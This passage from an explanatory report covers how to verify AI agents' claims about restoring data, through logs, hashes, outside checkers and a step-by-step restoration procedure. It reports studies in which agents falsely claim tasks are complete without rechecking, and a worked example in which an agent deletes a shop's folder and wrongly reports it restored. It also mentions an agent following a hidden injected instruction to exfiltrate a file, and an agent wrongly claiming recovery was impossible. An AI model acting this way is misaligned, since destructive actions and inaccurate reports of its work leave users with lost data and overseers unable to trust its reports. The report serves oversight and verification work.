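Standards for agent logs are still in draft. Two proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) define log formats. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) specifies signed records of messages, tool calls and results, which can include the Git version involved. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies records linked by a SHA-256 hash chain, with optional signatures. A broader international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, has reached the final-draft stage. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses, but Zhao notes that the Act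 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

Zhao also criticizes another IETF draft, on identity management for agents, because its minimum log fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could record that an agent ran a restore but omit the destination folder, which was wrong in the `tar` example.

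### Private data and the work of reading logs

A log detailed enough to check a restoration may also contain customer records, passwords and private messages, because these can appear in command output. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent records for at least 12 months, but caution that retention periods must also follow the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible.

Encryption eases this conflict. The system in *aiAuthZ* can make old contents permanently unreadable while keeping their hashes, so the chain still passes verification. A user could then prove that the agent made a particular tool call a year ago but could no longer read the call's output. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

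Logs also take time to read. In one AgentSight test, an agent followed a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server. This produced 521 events, which AgentSight merged into 37. A session with six agents still had 3,153 events after merging.

To check a restoration, a user needs only the log entries about the damaged files, from the time of the damage onward. These are easy to find if the log has separate fields for paths and times. In tests on synthetic logs, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that searches by field returned only relevant entries for two kinds of question. For the same questions, only 1.3% and 7.7% of the results from plain text searches were relevant.

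Giving the logs to a second model may not save much work. When Dai and colleagues gave models the outside log along with the harness's record, the models were no better at identifying what had gone wrong in a run. The researchers did not ask the models to find alterations using both records, and instead used a program to make that comparison.

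## Choosing and running the checks

Logs, hashes and saved copies help only if a person or program compares them with the current state at the right time. It is easiest to have the agent do this because it already has the tools. Several experiments from 2026 tested how well agents check their own work and what changes when something outside the agent does the checking.

### How well agents check themselves

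Giving an agent a way to read the actual state can reduce its false claims. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested this with tools that could report success when the requested change hadn't been made, or failure when it had. Three models did each task twice with the same fault, once with a function that checked the actual result and once without.

Across 144 pairs of runs, the check reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5). The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided these errors by reporting cautiously. In another 27 pairs, the tool's output overstated a change that was only partly complete, as when a restore brings back only some of the files. In those pairs, the check increased the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points.

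Wang built the faults into the tests, mostly in simulated environments, so the results measure how much a check helps when a tool misreports, not how often tools do so. A cautious agent that writes "I couldn't confirm the restore" has said nothing false, but it leaves the user to find out whether the data are back.

If the acknowledgment of a restore is lost, an agent can't tell by reasoning alone whether the restore succeeded, so it needs to check. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* recommends a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is for systems where changes take time to appear. Without it, an agent may mistake a delay for a failure and run the restore again.

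Agents often don't check their work even when they can. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Astra) on 30 tasks, such as standing up a row of dominoes, in which they controlled simulated robot arms through 13 interfaces. A program judged each outcome from the objects' recorded positions and did not tell the agent the result. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so at the end of 70.9%. Overall, 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

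The agents made most of their false claims without looking again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex), although they often had the evidence. In one attempt, Codex mentioned that a domino had fallen and still declared the task done. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh conversation, only the task and the last camera images the agent had received. It recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it accepted more than 95% of the true ones. These figures cover 23 tasks and exclude six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image and one that neither agent completed.

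In a test with Claude Code, checking individual actions did not prevent false claims of completion. The published percentages work out to 14 false claims in 60 attempts without such checks, 13 when the interface reported failed grasps and placements, and 15 when it also retried them. This fits the end-to-end argument for checking the finished result. The rates may not apply to file work, though, because a camera image is harder to read than a file listing.

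Asking the agent again is no substitute for evidence. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) repeated their question to six models in cases where the models had reported a half-finished task as complete, and all 820 answers repeated the error. Even with the earlier wrong answer deleted from the conversation, no model was correct more than 0.6% of the time.

The models' false reports of completion also rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away the tool for the last step and assigned that step to another system, even though the task's progress was the same. Some models may have meant only that they had nothing left to do. An agent without permission to restore a database could likewise call its work complete while the database is still empty.

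### Letting an outside rule decide

The same study compared rules for deciding when a task is over. Eight models worked on two-step scheduling and customer-support tasks, with 576 runs under each rule. One rule required the model to end each message with a marker stating its progress, and ended the session if the model reported completion or left the marker out. The models completed 40.8% of tasks under this rule. Under another rule, a program outside the model checked the environment for remaining work, and the models completed 81.1% of tasks.

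The outside rule does not explain the whole difference. The program's follow-up message allowed the model to use default values, as the user's messages did under the marker rule. With a differently worded message without this permission, the outside rule also reached only 40.8%, and 59.0% of its sessions stalled. False claims of completion also explain little of the marker rule's poor result. They ended 1.6% of its sessions, while missing markers ended 22.7%.

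The study is therefore weak evidence about how many false claims an outside rule would catch, but it shows that a harness shouldn't stop based only on the model's report. The models also reported finished tasks as unfinished. In a separate test on tau2-bench, GPT-6 Astra's reports were correct at every point partway through a task, once Wang and colleagues set aside a formatting error, but at only 48.1% of points after the task was finished. An agent that mistakes a finished restoration for an unfinished one may keep changing files that are already correct. To avoid both errors, a harness can keep a restoration open until a comparison shows that the current state matches the baseline, and then block further changes.

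### Four possible checkers

| Checker | Independence | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent | None | A few tool calls | Its own mistaken assumptions, and anything it doesn't look at again |
| A second model reading the report | Separate judgment, but the agent wrote much of the evidence | Seconds per report | Anything missing from the report or transcript |
| A program reading the state | High, if the agent can't change the program or the baseline | Some setup, then seconds to minutes per check | Anything outside the stated scope |
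| The user | High | Minutes of close attention | Small differences, especially when everything seems to work |

The faults a second model can catch depend on the material it receives. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. When the fault did not change the final reply, a model that saw only the request and the reply flagged faulty runs no more often than clean ones. The same model, given the full record and told to check each step, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

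The step-by-step judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of these promises every time it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. It was a small, older model (Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters), so current models may do better. The result still suggests asking separately whether each step was right and whether each statement in the agent's report is true.

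The full record can also fall short. In an example from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent emails the requested slides to the requested group. The record looks like routine internal mail, but the group includes an outside address. A judge can find that address only by looking up the group's members.

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether a stronger judge would make up for such missing evidence. An agent edited a web page to attract more sign-ups from simulated visitors, and claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although 56% of the changes had no effect or made things worse. A stronger model read the complete files and every change, but didn't see the number of sign-ups. It accepted 40% of the useless or harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. When success meant meeting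 a visible list of requirements, such as an email field and exactly three steps, the same model made no errors. This was a pilot with three runs per condition. Checking a restored file resembles the second task if the judge has the baseline, but without it the judge has to infer what the file used to contain.

A checker that can inspect the state still needs a baseline. *StateAct* (2026) describes a separate model that checked desktop tasks using the instructions and the computer's state, without the agent's account. The model approved 68 of 76 imperfect results. It could catch missing files and wrong paths, but when the agent had misread a source document, the checker tended to misread it too. Comparing hashes against a baseline avoids this problem because it requires no interpretation.

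A comparison program can still miss the same files or settings that the agent missed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) used a separately written program to check results, but notes that the check still depends on the shared written specification. If the specification omits a settings folder, both programs will ignore it. The checkers in *OpenComputer* (2026) therefore read an application's preferences, history and metadata as well as its main document, and the project tests each checker on the real application. A user can do a simple version of this test by changing one character in a copy of the data and confirming that the comparison reports the change.

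The program should also test for unwanted changes. *Task-State Governance* (2026) requires evidence both that the requested change happened and that protected values stayed the same.

People are independent of the agent but easily miss hidden errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks per person, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. Participants had been told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

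A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a user who has just read an agent's confession may also be careful for only a short time. Better displays of an agent's steps may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display raised people's confidence without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

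When checking a restoration, it is usually best for a program to make the comparison and for the user to set its scope and judge the differences it finds. The judges that Advani tested performed weakly, so current evidence favors using second models to choose which reports to examine first. A second observer may also help, as in Advani's telecom tasks, where false successes made up only 3% of failures.

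### A procedure for restoring data

Steps 1 to 3 have to happen before the agent starts work.

1. Fix the scope by listing the folders, databases, settings and services that a restoration would have to cover.
2. Take a baseline of everything on the list, including full copies of anything that exists nowhere else.
3. Store the baseline where the agent can't write.
4. After any damage, stop further writes by the agent and by other programs.
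5. Restore into a separate copy, so that a failed attempt doesn't destroy what is left.
6. Compare the copy with the baseline, and explain every difference.
7. Run a behavioral test on the copy, using an input with a known result.
8. Replace the damaged state with the copy, and repeat the comparison.

Suppose a small online shop runs on a Linux server from the folder /srv/shop. The folder contains source code in Git, an untracked settings file called .env, and a SQLite database, shop.db. At 9:00 the owner commits and pushes all the code as commit a41c, makes a manifest of the folder, and copies .env. The owner also copies the database with SQLite's backup command, which works while the shop is running, and hashes the copy's rows. The owner stores all of this in an account the agent can't use.

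At 14:06 the agent deletes the folder by mistake. It downloads the code again from the Git server, starts the program as a test, and reports at 14:10 that the project is restored and working. The program starts because it falls back on default settings and creates an empty database.

The owner ends the agent's session and pauses the original shop program, which has been running all along. Pausing is safer than quitting because Linux keeps the contents of a deleted file as long as a program still has the file open, so quitting could destroy the latest version of the database. The command `lsof +L1` lists such files, and shop.db is among them. The owner copies it to another disk, along with any journal file that SQLite has open.

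Next, the owner builds a separate copy in /srv/shop-restored from commit a41c, the saved .env and the rescued database.

| Item | Baseline at 9:00 | Agent's version | Separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked files | Commit a41c | Match | Match |
| .env | Hash and permissions recorded | Missing | Match |
| Orders in shop.db | 1,240 | 0 | 1,252 |
| Program starts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SQLite's `sqldiff` tool, which lists the differences between two databases, shows that the 1,240 earlier orders are unchanged and that the 12 extra orders date from after 9:00. The payment provider's records show 12 payments in the same period, so the owner accepts the orders as genuine. Restoring the 9:00 backup would have made the database match the baseline exactly, but it would have erased those orders.

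Before the behavioral test, the owner disconnects the copy from email and payments so that it can't contact customers. The test is to open an old order and check its total, and the agent's version would have failed it. The owner then reconnects both services in the copy's settings, ends the paused program, renames the agent's folder instead of deleting it, and moves the copy into place. Because moving the files was also a change, the owner runs the comparison again before the shop takes new orders.

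If the original program had already quit, the owner would have had to start from the 9:00 backup and re-enter the 12 orders from payment records and confirmation emails. An honest report would then describe 1,240 orders as restored and 12 as reconstructed.

### Matching the check to the state

| Kind of state | Check that settles it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked files | `git diff` against a commit noted in advance, plus `git status` | Untracked and ignored files, most permissions |
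| Untracked files | A manifest with paths, permissions and hashes | Files that the manifest never listed |
| Databases | Row hashes, or a row-by-row comparison with a restored backup | Genuine changes made since the backup |
| Cloud settings | An export from the provider, compared with one made earlier | Hidden values such as passwords, and changes that haven't taken effect yet |
| External effects | The records of whoever received the message or payment | What people did as a result |

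Cloud settings can look restored when they aren't. If an agent deletes a storage volume and creates another with the same name, the new volume is empty, and the provider will usually give it a different internal identifier. Other services may still refer to the old identifier, so the export should include identifiers as well as names. For access rules, the user also needs to try a connection that should work and one that the rules should block.

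### When the agent says recovery is impossible

If an agent says that data are gone, writes should stay stopped until somebody has tested the claim, and nobody should create a new folder or volume in place of the old one. On a local disk, the system can reuse the space of deleted files at any time, so even installing recovery software there may overwrite them. It is safer to shut the computer down and work from a copy of the disk.

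The user can ask the agent which places it searched and which commands it ran. An agent that looked only at the local disk has not ruled out copies in cloud version histories, editor checkpoints, leftover Git objects or a colleague's clone. The agent can help search these places, provided its access is read-only.

The next step is to check the provider's documentation, since in the Replit case it already contradicted the agent's claim. The user needs to find out whether the service keeps deleted items, whether its rollback covers this type of data, and how long each option remains available. It makes sense to try the option that expires first, preferably by restoring to a separate location.

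If the documentation describes no way to undo the deletion, the user should contact support with the exact time it happened and the identifier of what was lost. The user can also ask whether the company holds backups that customers can't see, and whether it can suspend any automatic cleanup. One negative answer may not be final, as the PocketOS case showed.

If all of this fails, the user should keep a list of every place searched so that the next person can look elsewhere.
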